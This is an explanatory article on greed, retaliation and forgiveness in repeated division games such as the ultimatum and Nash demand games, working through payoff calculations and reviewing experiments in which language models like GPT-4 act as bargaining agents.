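# Retaliation, forgiveness and reciprocity when language-model agents divide a resource over repeated rounds

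## What counts as greed, retaliation and forgiveness in a repeated division game?

In a repeated division game, two players split something of fixed size, see the result, and then split a fresh amount of the same size, for some number of rounds. Economists first ran such games with people. Researchers now also use large language models as players. These are programs such as GPT-4 or Claude that answer text with text, and they become agents when their answers count as moves. The interest is partly practical. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, points to shopping assistants that already make purchases for people and to experimental markets with agents on both sides of the deal. An agent that bargains repeatedly with the same counterpart will eventually face one that asks for too much, and whether a fair split lasts depends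 on how the agent responds.

Suppose two agents, A and B, split 100 units every round and have so far taken 50 each. A then claims 70, while B still expects 50. The effect on each agent depends on the payoff rule, and experiments with language models use three such rules.

### Three payoff rules

In the **ultimatum game**, one agent, the proposer, suggests how to split the resource, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. For example, if A proposes to keep 70 and give B 30, B can deny A the 70 only by giving up its own 30.

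In the **demand game**, also known as the Nash demand game or divide-a-dollar, both agents state a demand at the same time. If the two demands fit within the total, each agent gets what it asked for, and anything unclaimed is lost. If they don't fit, both get nothing. Here A's 70 and B's 50 add up to 120, so A's greed leaves both with nothing before B can react. A transcript in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) shows how quickly this can happen. Phi-3-medium, a small model from Microsoft, asks for $0.40 of a dollar while its partner asks for $0.50, and both collect. After calculating that there was room for a little more, Phi-3-medium asks for $0.45, but its partner simultaneously raises its demand to $0.75. The demands now total $1.20, so neither gets anything.

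The **proportional split rule** is gentler. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, use it for games in which agents split items such as hats, books or coins. If the agents demand *x* and *y* of a quantity *Q*, the first receives

*Q* · *x* / max(*Q*, *x* + *y*)

and the second receives the same with *y* on top. Demands that fit within the total pay out in full, and larger ones shrink in proportion. A's 70 against B's 50 now brings A 100 × 70/120, or 58.3 units, and leaves B with 41.7. Greed has paid. It would have paid still better at the maximum: a claim of 100 against B's 50 brings 66.7. Whatever B claims, a larger claim gets A a larger share.

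With a plain sum of money this would do little harm overall, since two agents who both claim everything still end up with 50 each. Piche and colleagues create a real conflict under the rule by making the items worth more to one agent than to the other. In their game Trust-and-Split, ten coins are worth 10 points each to one agent and 1 point each to the other, and chance decides in each round who has the higher value. If the high-value agent always takes all ten coins, a round yields 100 points, an average of 50 per agent. If both always claim all ten, they get five coins each and the round yields 55 points, an average of 27.5 per agent. An equal split is therefore the wrong standard for judging greed in that game, because claiming all ten coins is cooperative for the high-value agent and greedy for the other.

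### How a partner can answer

A demand is greedy if it exceeds an equal or previously agreed share. The term refers only to the size of the demand, whatever the motive. A may have miscounted, or may want to see what B will tolerate.

Suppose A claims 70 again in the next round. B can concede by lowering its demand, hold firm by repeating its demand of 50, or escalate by demanding more. The table gives the payoffs, A's first, with 30 as the concession and 70 as the escalation.

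| B's answer to A's second claim of 70 | Demand game | Proportional split rule |
|---|---|---|
| Concedes (claims 30) | 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 |
| Holds firm (claims 50) | 0 / 0 | 58.3 / 41.7 |
| Escalates (claims 70) | 0 / 0 | 50 / 50 |

An ultimatum responder has fewer options. It can concede by accepting the offer or hold firm by rejecting it. It can escalate only after it becomes the proposer, if the experiment swaps the roles.

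Retaliation is an action that lowers the partner's payoff in response to its earlier greed. Under the proportional rule, B has to raise its demand to retaliate effectively, because A still profits if B repeats its demand of 50. In the demand game, B can punish A severely without asking for more than half. If B repeats its fair demand, A gets zero instead of the 70 it would have received if B had lowered its demand.

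An agent that answers 50 in every round out of habit makes the same moves as one that answers 50 to retaliate against A, so a reader can't tell them apart from the moves alone. The agent's written reasoning might show which it is, to the extent that the reader trusts it.

Reciprocity is the wider notion of responding in kind to a partner's earlier actions. Piche and colleagues describe it as "punishing greedy behaviour and rewarding cooperation". The agent that always answers 50 is not reciprocal in this sense, even though a greedy partner gains nothing from its greed.

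Forgiveness is a return to cooperation, or to a fair split, after the partner has been greedy. Researchers' definitions differ on whether the partner must reform first. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran computer tournaments of game strategies around 1980, counted forgiveness among the marks of a successful strategy. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* summarizes his meaning as resuming cooperation once the opponent has reformed. Affonso uses a more generous measure, which is how often a model cooperates right after its partner has failed to, whether or not the partner has reformed. An agent that always waits for its partner to reform can therefore be perfectly forgiving by Axelrod's standard and score zero on Affonso's. In the demand game, a claim of 50 by A's partner is punishment as long as A asks for 70, and forgiveness in the round when A comes back down.

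### How past rounds reach a language model

All of this assumes that B knows what A did. A language model in these experiments does not remember earlier rounds by itself, because its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, do not change during the game. The experimenter therefore gives it a record of earlier rounds as text.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, and Affonso follows it. They first turn the payoffs into written rules. They then write a prompt containing the rules, a record of both players' moves and payoffs in earlier rounds, and a question about the next move. The other player gets its own prompt. Once both have answered, the program adds the new moves and payoffs to the record, and the next round starts with a new, slightly longer prompt. In round 3 of the example above, B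 would read the rules, then that both players demanded 50 in round 1 and received it, then that A demanded 70 in round 2 and both received nothing, and finally the question of what to demand now. Any adjustment B makes to A comes from reading that text, a process machine-learning researchers call in-context learning.

The experimenter therefore chooses the history length, which is the number of past rounds included in the prompt. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) show the models only the previous round in most experiments, two rounds in another, and the full record when the models play each other for ten rounds.

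The history in the prompt can be invented. In the one-round version, Pal and colleagues state in the prompt what the model and the other agent chose last time and ask for the next move, fifty times for each possible outcome. This shows how the model reacts to every outcome, including those it would hardly ever reach on its own. The setup is somewhat artificial, since a model may treat a single sentence about its own earlier move differently from a long record of moves it really made.

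Piche and colleagues change their models' weights by training them over many practice games, but the trained agent then plays from its prompt like any other.

### The prisoner's dilemma and its strategies

Most of the evidence on forgiveness comes from a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper call these the most common values in the literature. In a single round, defecting always earns more points than cooperating, 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Yet both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If they take turns exploiting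 each other, each gets 5 points every two rounds, compared with 6 if both always cooperate.

Pal, Piche and Affonso all use these payoffs. Akata and colleagues use 10, 8, 5 and 0. In their version, mutual defection earns five eighths as much as mutual cooperation, compared with a third in the standard one, so players lose relatively less in a long feud.

Defection closely matches a greedy demand under the proportional rule, because in both cases the greedy move is the best reply to anything the partner does. The demand game differs because retaliating lowers a player's own payoff for the round. If the partner is going to claim 70, the best reply within the round is to claim 30, and refusing the demand forfeits those 30 units. Defecting against a defector, however, gains a point over cooperating. A model that defects after a defection may therefore be retaliating, or may just be picking the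 move with the higher payoff, whereas a model that rejects 30 units in an ultimatum game can't be doing it to increase that round's payoff.

Studies of language models often use the names that theorists have given to strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The five strategies below all start by cooperating and continue to cooperate as long as both players do. The last three columns give the next move after each of the other outcomes, based on the definitions of Pal and colleagues.

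| Strategy | In one line | After being exploited | After exploiting the partner | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Copy the partner's last move | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Copy the partner's last move, but let a defection pass with a small probability *q* | Cooperate with probability *q* | Cooperate | Cooperate with probability *q* |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for ever | Defect | Defect | Defect |
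| Win-stay lose-shift | Repeat the last move if it earned 5 or 3, change it if it earned 1 or 0 | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Forgiver | Punish a defection once, then offer cooperation again whatever the partner does | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) named the Forgiver strategy in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, which studies the version of the game where players take turns to move. To test forgiveness, they compared Forgiver, which always forgives, with grim trigger, which never does. An agent that sees only the last round can still play grim trigger and defect forever, because its own defection in that round is enough to trigger the next one.

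Four of the five strategies defect after being exploited, so a single act of retaliation is very weak evidence of which one an agent is playing. The following rounds are better evidence. Suppose the partner defects once and then cooperates for good. Tit-for-tat and Forgiver punish for one round and return to cooperation. Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift both keep defecting, the latter because defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points and it repeats moves that score well. These two behave differently only if the partner defects a second time, after which win-stay lose-shift goes back to cooperating and grim trigger does not.

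Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another accident ends the cycle. In a division game, the harm depends heavily on the payoff rule. Suppose A and B each copy the other's last demand, and A once asks for 70 by mistake while B asks for 50. In the demand game, both get nothing that round because the demands total 120. In the next round A asks for 50 and B for 70, so they again get nothing, and this continues for the rest of the game. Under the proportional rule the same alternation is harmless, because the agents take turns receiving 58.3 and 41.7 and each averages 50.

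Tit-for-tat in a division game therefore needs definitions of cooperating and defecting, because copying the other agent's number is not enough. In Piche and colleagues' prompt for their item-splitting game, cooperating means leaving each kind of item to the agent who values it more, or splitting it equally if both value it the same. Defecting means claiming everything.

### Conditional cooperation rates

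Language models seldom follow any of these strategies exactly, so researchers also measure how often agents cooperate. Affonso defines two conditional cooperation rates. The first is the share of rounds following a partner's cooperation in which the agent cooperates, and the second is the same share for rounds following a partner's defection. Here is an invented game of ten rounds, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

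| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | C |
| Agent | C | C | C | D | C | D | D | C | C | C |

The agent makes nine replies in ten rounds, one in each round after the first. Six follow a cooperative move by the partner (rounds 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 and 10), and the agent cooperates in five of them, or 83%. Three follow a defection (rounds 4, 7 and 8), and the agent cooperates in one of them, or 33%. This 33% is Affonso's forgiveness rate, and the remaining 67% is the retaliation rate.

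The second rate combines two situations that the strategies above treat differently. The agent's one forgiving move, in round 8, came after both players had defected. The only time it alone was exploited, in round 3, it retaliated. A Forgiver player forgives 0% of the time after being exploited and 100% of the time after mutual defection, so its combined rate depends on how often each situation occurs. Pal and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the two situations separately.

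A lasting grudge lowers the rate at which an agent cooperates after its partner cooperates. Suppose a partner defects in round 2 of ten and cooperates in all the others. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect in round 3, so both have a cooperation rate of zero after defection. After the partner cooperates, tit-for-tat cooperates eight times out of eight and grim trigger once out of eight.

In a demand game, researchers must first decide which demands count as cooperative. If any demand up to 50 does, an agent that responds to a greedy demand by giving in and claiming 30 gets the same score as one that keeps claiming 50, although the first gives its partner 70 units and the second leaves its partner with nothing. Affonso computes the two rates only for cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games. For the bargaining games, he reports how much each model demands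 and how much its demands vary.

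## When is it worth punishing a greedy partner?

Retaliation is worthwhile if it brings a better split soon enough to make up for what the player loses by retaliating. In the demand game and the ultimatum game, the player gives up its own share for the round, while under the proportional split rule it may lose nothing.

### Holding firm in the demand game

Suppose A and B divide 100 units in each of ten rounds, and A demands 70 from the start. If B gives in at once and claims 30 every time, it earns 300 units over the game. If B claims 50 instead, both get nothing until A comes down to 50, and B gets 50 a round after that. If A yields after *k* lost rounds, B's total is

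50 × (10 − *k*) = 500 − 50*k*

B still earns 350 with three lost rounds. With four it earns 300, the same as if it had conceded at the start, and with more than four it earns less.

B can't know *k* in advance, but it can decide round by round. By holding firm for one more round, B gives up the 30 units it could have had. If A then yields, B earns 50 rather than 30 in every remaining round. In round 1 that gain totals 9 × 20 = 180 units, so a one-in-six chance that A will yield is enough to justify holding firm. In round 8 the gain is only 40 units, and B needs a 75% chance. In round 9 it is 20 units, so B should concede even if it is certain that A is about to yield.

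A loses more than B in each round of the standoff, because A could have 50 units by yielding and B only 30. If B gives in after two lost rounds, A finishes with 560 units, more than the 500 it would have earned from equal splits throughout. If B gives in after three, A finishes with 490, less than it would have earned from equal splits.

Economists call this standoff a war of attrition. Both sides lose as long as it lasts, and each hopes the other will concede first. In the model that *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) builds on, each player might be a stubborn type who never concedes, and a player's reputation is the probability that it is one. If the players are otherwise similar, the one with the weaker reputation concedes immediately with a probability of 1 minus the ratio of the weaker reputation to the stronger. For example, if B has a 20% chance of being stubborn and A a 10% chance,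 A concedes immediately half the time. A player with no reputation for stubbornness always concedes immediately, and a single concession destroys a reputation because a stubborn type would never make one. The model describes delay in splitting a single surplus, whereas A and B divide a new sum each round. Still, if the history shows that B once settled for 30, A has a good reason to ask for 70 again.

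### Why a threat can be credible

An equal split is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its demand alone. If B claims 50, A gets nothing by asking for more and less than 50 by asking for less. But any other pair of demands that adds up to 100, such as 70 for A and 30 for B, is also an equilibrium. If A will always claim 70, B can do no better than claim 30. B's claim of 50 therefore deters A from claiming more only if A believes that B will keep making it.

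B could also threaten to demand all 100 units for the rest of the game. This threat is credible, even though B would earn nothing either, because mutual demands of 100 are also an equilibrium. If both players demand 100, neither can do better by changing its own demand, since any positive claim takes the total over 100. The equilibrium isn't very robust, though, because a player loses nothing by stopping and both would do better by agreeing to go back to 50 each.

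Whether it is worth punishing a greedy partner depends on the exact rules. In *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2022) use a repeated game with a known number of rounds, in which each player must demand between 1 and 99 of 100 units. Under these limits, it is no longer an equilibrium for both players to demand the maximum, because either could gain a unit by demanding 1 instead. It is an equilibrium for the punisher to demand 99 and the offender 1. Players could threaten that split as a punishment, and the punisher would receive 99 units for carrying it out.

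### Rejecting offers when the end is known

Now suppose A proposes a split in each of ten rounds, B accepts or rejects it, and both know that round 10 is the last. In round 10, B has no future offers to influence. Accepting even 1 unit beats rejecting it, so A offers 1. In round 9, both already know what will happen in round 10, so a rejection can't improve the next offer, and B again accepts 1 unit. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, implies that A always makes the smallest possible offer and B never rejects it.

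B might announce that it will reject any offer below 50. If A believed this, offering 50 would be its best reply, and the two strategies would form a Nash equilibrium. But if A offered less, B would have to give up money to carry out the threat. Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan (2023), in *Ultimatum game*, call it a non-credible threat for that reason. They also note that people don't play as the theory predicts, since proposers tend to offer 30 to 40% of the money and responders tend to reject offers below 20 to 25%.

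Backward induction also requires A to be sure that B will accept any offer in the last round, and B to be sure that A is sure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes how weakening this certainty changes that game. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if players see some chance that their partner follows tit-for-tat, two rational players can cooperate until shortly before a known end. Similarly, in the ultimatum game, as long as A suspects that B might reject low offers no matter how much it loses, B has a reason to reject low offers in early rounds to maintain that suspicion.

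As before, rejecting an offer then means that B gives up income now but may earn more later. If A offers 30 and raises its offer to 50 after *k* rejections, B earns 500 − 50*k* over ten rounds, compared with 300 if it accepts 30 every round.

If the game has no known last round, rejection can make sense without any doubt about B's type. Suppose each round is followed by another with continuation probability *δ*, and A responds to B's behavior as follows. If B ever accepts a low offer, A offers almost nothing from then on, but if B rejects it, A goes back to offering 50. Accepting 30 today then earns B 30 units and very little afterwards. Rejecting it earns nothing today and 50 in every later round, of which B can expect *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Rejecting is better if

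50*δ*/(1 − *δ*) > 30

which holds for any *δ* above 0.375.

### When rejection is rational punishment

Aleksanyan and colleagues propose a general test for whether a responder can hope to force better offers. Rejecting an offer is worthwhile in the long run if the responder regrets losing it less than the proposer regrets not having made a better one. They develop the test with a theory of regret, but in the simplest version regret is the difference in expected money. Suppose the proposer, A, can keep either 70 or 50 units out of 100. When the responder, B, rejects the low offer, B loses 30 units, while A loses the 50 it would have kept by offering an equal split. B can therefore hold out longer than A if it rejects the low offer more than half the time.

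The test gives a different result if A's alternative to keeping 70 is to keep only 30. With each rejection, B now loses 30 units and A also misses out on only 30, so B has no advantage and rejecting is pointless. Experimenters have found that people do reject an unfair offer more often when the proposer could have split equally than when the only alternative was overly generous. The usual explanation is that people judge the proposer's intentions. Aleksanyan and colleagues argue that responders may simply see no hope of getting the generous offer. The two explanations lead to different predictions when the responder is richer than the proposer. A rich responder feels the lost money less, so on Aleksanyan and colleagues' regret account it should demand more, whereas they think a concern for fairness would lead it to demand less.

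Repeated play gives people a reason to be fair, but they also seem to become tougher when they can influence a partner's future offers. Slembeck (1999), in *Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining*, had people play repeated ultimatum games against the same opponent. They were more competitive on average, and had more conflict, than players in the traditional design, who face a new opponent each round. He also found a significant number of "tough" players alongside the fair ones seen in earlier experiments.

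### Which reactions keep offers fair?

In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) analyze which habits could keep offers fair in a population of proposers and responders. In the simplified game, the proposer offers either half or a small share, and the responder demands either half or the small share. Both choose at the same time, and the deal fails only if a low offer meets a high demand. A fair player always chooses half, and an unfair player always chooses the small share. A "complier" starts with half and then copies its partner's last choice. The researchers ask whether players who make fair deals with each other can keep out a few newcomers who are always unfair.

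They find that two compliers can sustain equal splits only in very short games. For example, suppose an unfair proposer offers 5 units out of 100. A complying responder demands 50 in the first round, so the proposer gets nothing. But the responder then copies the low offer by lowering its demand, and the proposer keeps 95 units in every later round. Over ten rounds, the unfair proposer earns 855 units, compared with 500 for one that always splits equally. Copying the partner is a way to retaliate in the prisoner's dilemma, but in this game a responder that copies ends up accepting the unfair split.

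The unfair proposer's average per round, counting the failed first one, is *δ*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the low offer as a share of the total. A fair proposer averages 1 − *h*, where *h* is the high offer. The compliers therefore hold out only if

*δ* < (1 − *h*)/(1 − *l*)

With *h* = 0.5 and *l* = 0.05, the limit is about 0.53, or an expected length of 2.1 rounds. A responder who always demands half does much better. Paired with a proposer who complies, it keeps out always-unfair pairs at any game length, because an unfair proposer never earns anything from it.

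Even this pair has a weakness. As long as all proposers are fair, complying responders earn exactly as much as tough ones, so nothing prevents compliers from spreading. Once compliers are common enough, unfair proposers can profit in long games. In simulations that began with everyone unfair, Mandal and colleagues found more fairness at a continuation probability of 0.3 than at 0.9, where pairs of compliers almost disappeared. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, reciprocal strategies usually need long games to succeed.

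The model leaves out an important feature of the ordinary ultimatum game, in which the responder sees the offer before answering and can reject it immediately. In the model, players also never make mistakes, and only two offers are possible. Still, rejecting once and then accepting is a poor strategy for an agent that faces the same proposer for many rounds, because the proposer loses one round and learns that greedy offers work.

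### Greed under the proportional rule

The proportional rule needs a different calculation, because agents still get something when their demands exceed the total. Suppose A and B are dividing ten hats and ten books. A values each hat at 10 points and each book at 1, and B values them the other way round. Piche and colleagues use the same two values in their item-splitting games.

If both cooperate, A claims only the hats and B only the books, and each earns 10 × 10 = 100 points. If A claims everything while B still claims only the books, A gets all ten hats, worth 100 points. Both have claimed the books, so each gets five, worth 5 points to A and 50 to B. A therefore earns 105 points and B earns 50. If both claim everything, each gets five hats and five books, for 50 + 5 = 55 points.

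| | B claims only books | B claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| **A claims only hats** | 100 / 100 | 50 / 105 |
| **A claims everything** | 105 / 50 | 55 / 55 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the partner does, claiming everything earns a player 5 extra points and lowers the partner's payoff by 50. If both players do it, each gets 55 instead of the 100 they would get if neither did. When A claims everything, B gains by retaliating in kind, which raises B's payoff from 50 to 55 and cuts A's from 105 to 55.

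Suppose B plays grim trigger, and each round leads to another with probability *δ*. A can expect 1/(1 − *δ*) rounds in total. If A always cooperates, it earns 100 in each. If it is greedy from the start, it earns 105 once and 55 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

100/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 105 + 55*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying by 1 − *δ* gives 100 ≥ 105 − 50*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 0.1. Even a 10% chance of another round is enough to deter greed. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.5.

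In this game, tit-for-tat deters greed as well as punishing forever does. If A is greedy and then returns to cooperation, it gains 5 points but earns 50 instead of 100 in the round when B punishes it, so the threshold is again 0.1.

In theory, a known last round removes the deterrent. *Evolutionary games on graphs* states that if the one-round game has a single Nash equilibrium, backward induction leaves repeating it every round as the only outcome. This applies to the hats-and-books game, where the only equilibrium is for both players to claim everything. A known end doesn't rule out fair splits in the demand game, which has many equilibria. Even for hats and books, the result may matter little in practice, because two grim-trigger players who cooperate for ten rounds earn 1,000 points each, and the most either could gain by deviating is 5 points in the last round. The Stanford Encyclopedia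 of Philosophy notes that cooperation in all but the last few rounds of a long game can be stable if players ignore such small differences. It also reports that people in long games with a fixed end behave much as they do when the end is uncertain, except in the final few rounds.

### Repetition allows many splits

Grim trigger can sustain unequal payoffs as well as equal ones. Suppose A claims everything in every second round, and B accepts this as long as A cooperates in the others. A averages 102.5 points and B 75. Although A is exploiting B, B still does better than the 55 it would get if cooperation broke down. If both are patient enough, neither gains by leaving the arrangement.

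This is an example of the folk theorem. *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023) states that all feasible and individually rational payoffs can arise in equilibrium if the game repeats indefinitely and players care enough about the future. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of outcomes produces them on average, and individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure against a partner determined to hurt it. That minimum is 55 points in the hats-and-books game, since a player can always claim everything. In the demand game it is zero, because the partner can demand all 100 units. Patient players can therefore sustain splits of 50–50, 70–30 or 95–5.

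The theorem describes what repetition makes possible, but it doesn't predict which split two agents will settle on. That also depends on things the payoffs don't determine, such as what each agent expects of the other and who gives way first. Either a fair split or a greedy one could last for ten rounds and be consistent with the theory. Researchers have to run the games to find out which split language models choose.

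### The cost of never forgiving

Everything so far assumes that players make the moves they intend. But an agent may miscalculate, or a program may misread its answer. A grim-trigger player responds to such an accident as if it were deliberate greed. If each of two agents makes a mistake in 1% of its moves, there is an 18% chance of at least one mistake in ten rounds and an 87% chance in a hundred. After the first mistake, two grim-trigger players in the hats-and-books game drop from 100 points a round to about 55 for the rest of the game.

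The damage is greater in the demand game. Suppose A accidentally demands 70 in round 2 of ten, and both agents respond by demanding 100 from then on. Each finishes with the 50 units it earned in round 1. If they had ignored the mistake and gone back to equal demands, each would have finished with 450.

Tit-for-tat recovers from mistakes better than grim trigger, but still poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if two players follow it with any fixed chance of error below one half, their long-run payoff is the average of the four possible payoffs, the same as if they had moved at random. A lower chance of error only delays the decline to this average, which for hats and books is (100 + 55 + 50 + 105)/4 = 77.5 points a round.

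Generous tit-for-tat is one remedy. The encyclopedia gives a formula from Molander for how often a player can forgive before greed starts to pay. Let *T* be the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for being exploited. The limit is the smaller of

1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)

For hats and books both come to 0.9. A greedy claim gains 5 points and a punishment costs 50, so punishing one greedy claim in ten is enough to cancel the gain in a long game. With the standard payoffs, the formula allows a player to forgive only a third of defections. (The encyclopedia's text gives 25%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

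Generosity helps only if mistakes are fairly rare. As the error rate approaches one half, the partner's moves become random no matter how others treat it, so the best reply is to defect every time.

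## Do models reject low offers until the split improves?

When language models play the ultimatum game repeatedly, responders reject some low offers, but mostly around or after the middle of the game. They also settle for much less than half.

In an early direct test, *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) had GPT-4 play against itself for five rounds, with 100 dollars to split in each and the same copy always making the offer. Before each move, the model received the rules, all earlier offers and answers, both players' total earnings and the number of rounds left. Guo prompted the model to maximize its total payoff over the five rounds and to pretend to be a human with three traits: payoff maximization, strategic thinking, and either "fairness concern" (for players Guo calls fair) or "selfishness" (for those Guo calls selfish). Neither player was told the other's traits.

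Guo ran 100 games for each of the four pairings, or 500 offers per pairing. The last two columns of the table show the average change in dollars from one offer to the next.

| Proposer / responder | Mean offer | Rejection rate | Rejection rate after a lowered offer | Change after acceptance | Change after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish / selfish | 28.6 | 5.0% | 7.7% | −3.7 | +6.2 |
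| Selfish / fair | 30.9 | 17.8% | 36.6% | −3.1 | +4.9 |
| Fair / selfish | 38.8 | 0.6% | 1.8% | −1.6 | +4.0 |
| Fair / fair | 40.3 | 4.4% | 16.4% | −0.8 | +7.6 |

Changing one word in the prompt to make an agent selfish instead of fair had a large effect. Selfish proposers offered about 10 dollars less than fair ones, and fair responders rejected offers far more often than selfish ones. Guo also fitted an equation for the chance of a rejection. For a fair responder facing a selfish proposer in round three, it gives a 64% chance of rejecting 20 dollars, 15% for 30 dollars and 2% for 40 dollars. For a selfish responder in the same position, it gives only a 13% chance of rejecting 20 dollars.

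Whether the proposer raised or lowered the offer may matter too. Fair responders facing selfish proposers rejected 36.6% of lowered offers and 3.6% of raised ones. But lowered offers also tend to be smaller, and Guo's equation doesn't separate the two effects.

The proposers couldn't see whether their partner was fair or selfish, but they offered selfish responders about 2 dollars less on average, presumably because those responders accepted almost everything. Offers to selfish responders fell throughout the game, while offers to fair ones stopped falling from round three onwards. Rejection therefore seems to have slowed or stopped the decline, but offers remained far below 50. A rejection raised the next offer by about 5 dollars, and two acceptances were enough to undo that increase.

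The 3.6% figure also implies that long standoffs were rare, since proposers tended to raise their offer after a rejection and fair responders hardly ever rejected a raised offer from a selfish proposer. GPT-4 typically rejected one offer, received a few dollars more, and accepted.

### Why the rejections cluster in round three

Based on the rates in the table, GPT-4 rejected about 139 of 2,000 offers. It rejected 72 in round three, or 18% of that round's offers, compared with two in round one and one in round five, the last.

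The lack of rejections in round five is easy to explain, because there are no later offers to influence. To find out why there were so few at the start, Guo looked at the brief explanations that the prompt asked the model to give before each decision. Guo used GPT-4 to sort them into categories and checked a random sample by hand.

In the first two rounds, responders accepted 158 offers of 30 dollars or less. In about two-thirds of their explanations, they expected offers to improve later without their having to reject the current one. They were usually wrong, since proposers tended to lower their offers after an acceptance. By round three, a responder that had accepted twice had often seen its share shrink twice. In all 72 explanations for rejecting an offer in that round, responders mentioned hoping for better offers, and in about 80% they also said offers had been getting worse or less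 fair. In the last two rounds, responders accepted 322 offers of 30 dollars or less, and in about 80% of their explanations for accepting, they noted that few rounds remained.

Guo concludes that round three is late enough for a responder to see the trend and early enough for it to try to reverse it. This is plausible, but a model's explanation isn't always a good guide to its decision. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that models cited tit-for-tat in a single-round ultimatum game, where there is no later round in which to copy the other player's move. The timing of the rejections is better evidence that GPT-4 was rejecting offers strategically. If it had simply disliked low offers, it should have rejected more of them late in the game, when they were more common.

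The prompt's instruction to think strategically and its count of the remaining rounds probably contributed to this pattern. Every player was assigned a "fair" or "selfish" character, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4 plays without one.

### What a rejection is worth

Guo's averages allow an estimate of whether rejecting paid off. When a selfish proposer faces a fair responder, an acceptance lowers the next offer by about 3 dollars and a rejection raises it by about 5, so the next offer is about 8 dollars higher if the responder rejects. If this gap lasts for the rest of the game and the responder accepts every later offer, a responder who is first offered 31 dollars would earn the following amounts.

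| Responder's choice | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every offer | 31 | 28 | 25 | 22 | 19 | 125 |
| Rejects only in round one | 0 | 36 | 33 | 30 | 27 | 126 |

Rejecting a 31-dollar offer in round one roughly breaks even, because it brings in 8 dollars more in each of the four remaining rounds, or 32 in total. In round three only two rounds remain, so rejecting the same offer brings in 16 dollars, for a net loss of 15. If the offer has fallen to 25 dollars by then, the net loss is 9. On these assumptions, a rejection in round three pays only if the offer is below 16 dollars.

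In purely monetary terms, GPT-4 therefore rejected offers at a bad time. Expecting better offers was justified, since proposers did raise them, but the increase was too small, and too few rounds were left, to make up for the share GPT-4 lost.

Holding out for an equal split would have been much worse. If each rejection raises the offer by 5 dollars, the responder has to reject offers of 31, 36, 41 and 46 before it gets an offer of 51 in round five. It would finish with 51 dollars, compared with 125 for accepting everything. Holding out can work against a proposer that jumps back to 50 after a rejection or two, as in the earlier calculations, but Guo's proposers changed their offers in small steps.

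The estimate treats the whole 8-dollar gap as an effect of the responder's choice, which is doubtful. Responders mostly rejected low offers, and an unusually low offer might have gone up next time anyway. A rejection would then be worth even less than the example suggests. But one rejection might also make a proposer more cautious for several rounds, which would widen the gap. The leveling-off of offers to fair responders is consistent with this, but Guo doesn't report what happened two or three rounds after a rejection.

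Rejecting an early offer would have paid most when both players were selfish. In that pairing, the gap between the two reactions was about 10 dollars and the mean offer was under 29, so by the same reasoning a rejection in round one would have gained the responder about 11 dollars. Selfish responders nevertheless rejected only 5% of offers over the whole game. When both players were fair, the mean offer was about 40 dollars, and an early rejection would have cost the responder more than it gained.

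If rejected offers averaged 25 dollars for both fair and selfish responders, then against a selfish proposer a fair responder earned about 26.50 dollars a round and a selfish one about 27.30. The proposer earned about 56 dollars a round against the fair responder and 68 against the selfish one. The fair responder's toughness therefore cost the proposer about 12 dollars a round and the responder about 80 cents, so rejection was quite effective as punishment but does not seem to have raised the responder's earnings.

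### Ten rounds with survey personas

Guan, He and colleagues (2025) ran a longer test in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, which introduces Light Society, a system for simulating large populations with language models. As one check on how human-like the agents are, they had 300 pairs play the ultimatum game for ten rounds.

Each agent received a persona built from the World Values Survey, a survey of people's values and living conditions in many countries. A typical persona gives the agent's age, country, family, education, job, religion and income. Guan and colleagues don't say which model played the ultimatum game, although they used Gemini 2.0 Flash for most of their trust games. They also don't print the prompt, so it is unclear whether the agents knew the game would end after round ten.

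The mean offer fell from 40.0 out of 100 in the first round to 26.9 in the last. The rejection rate rose through the middle rounds to a peak of 19.0% in round seven, then fell to around 2% by the end, even though the mean offer was by then a third lower than at the start.

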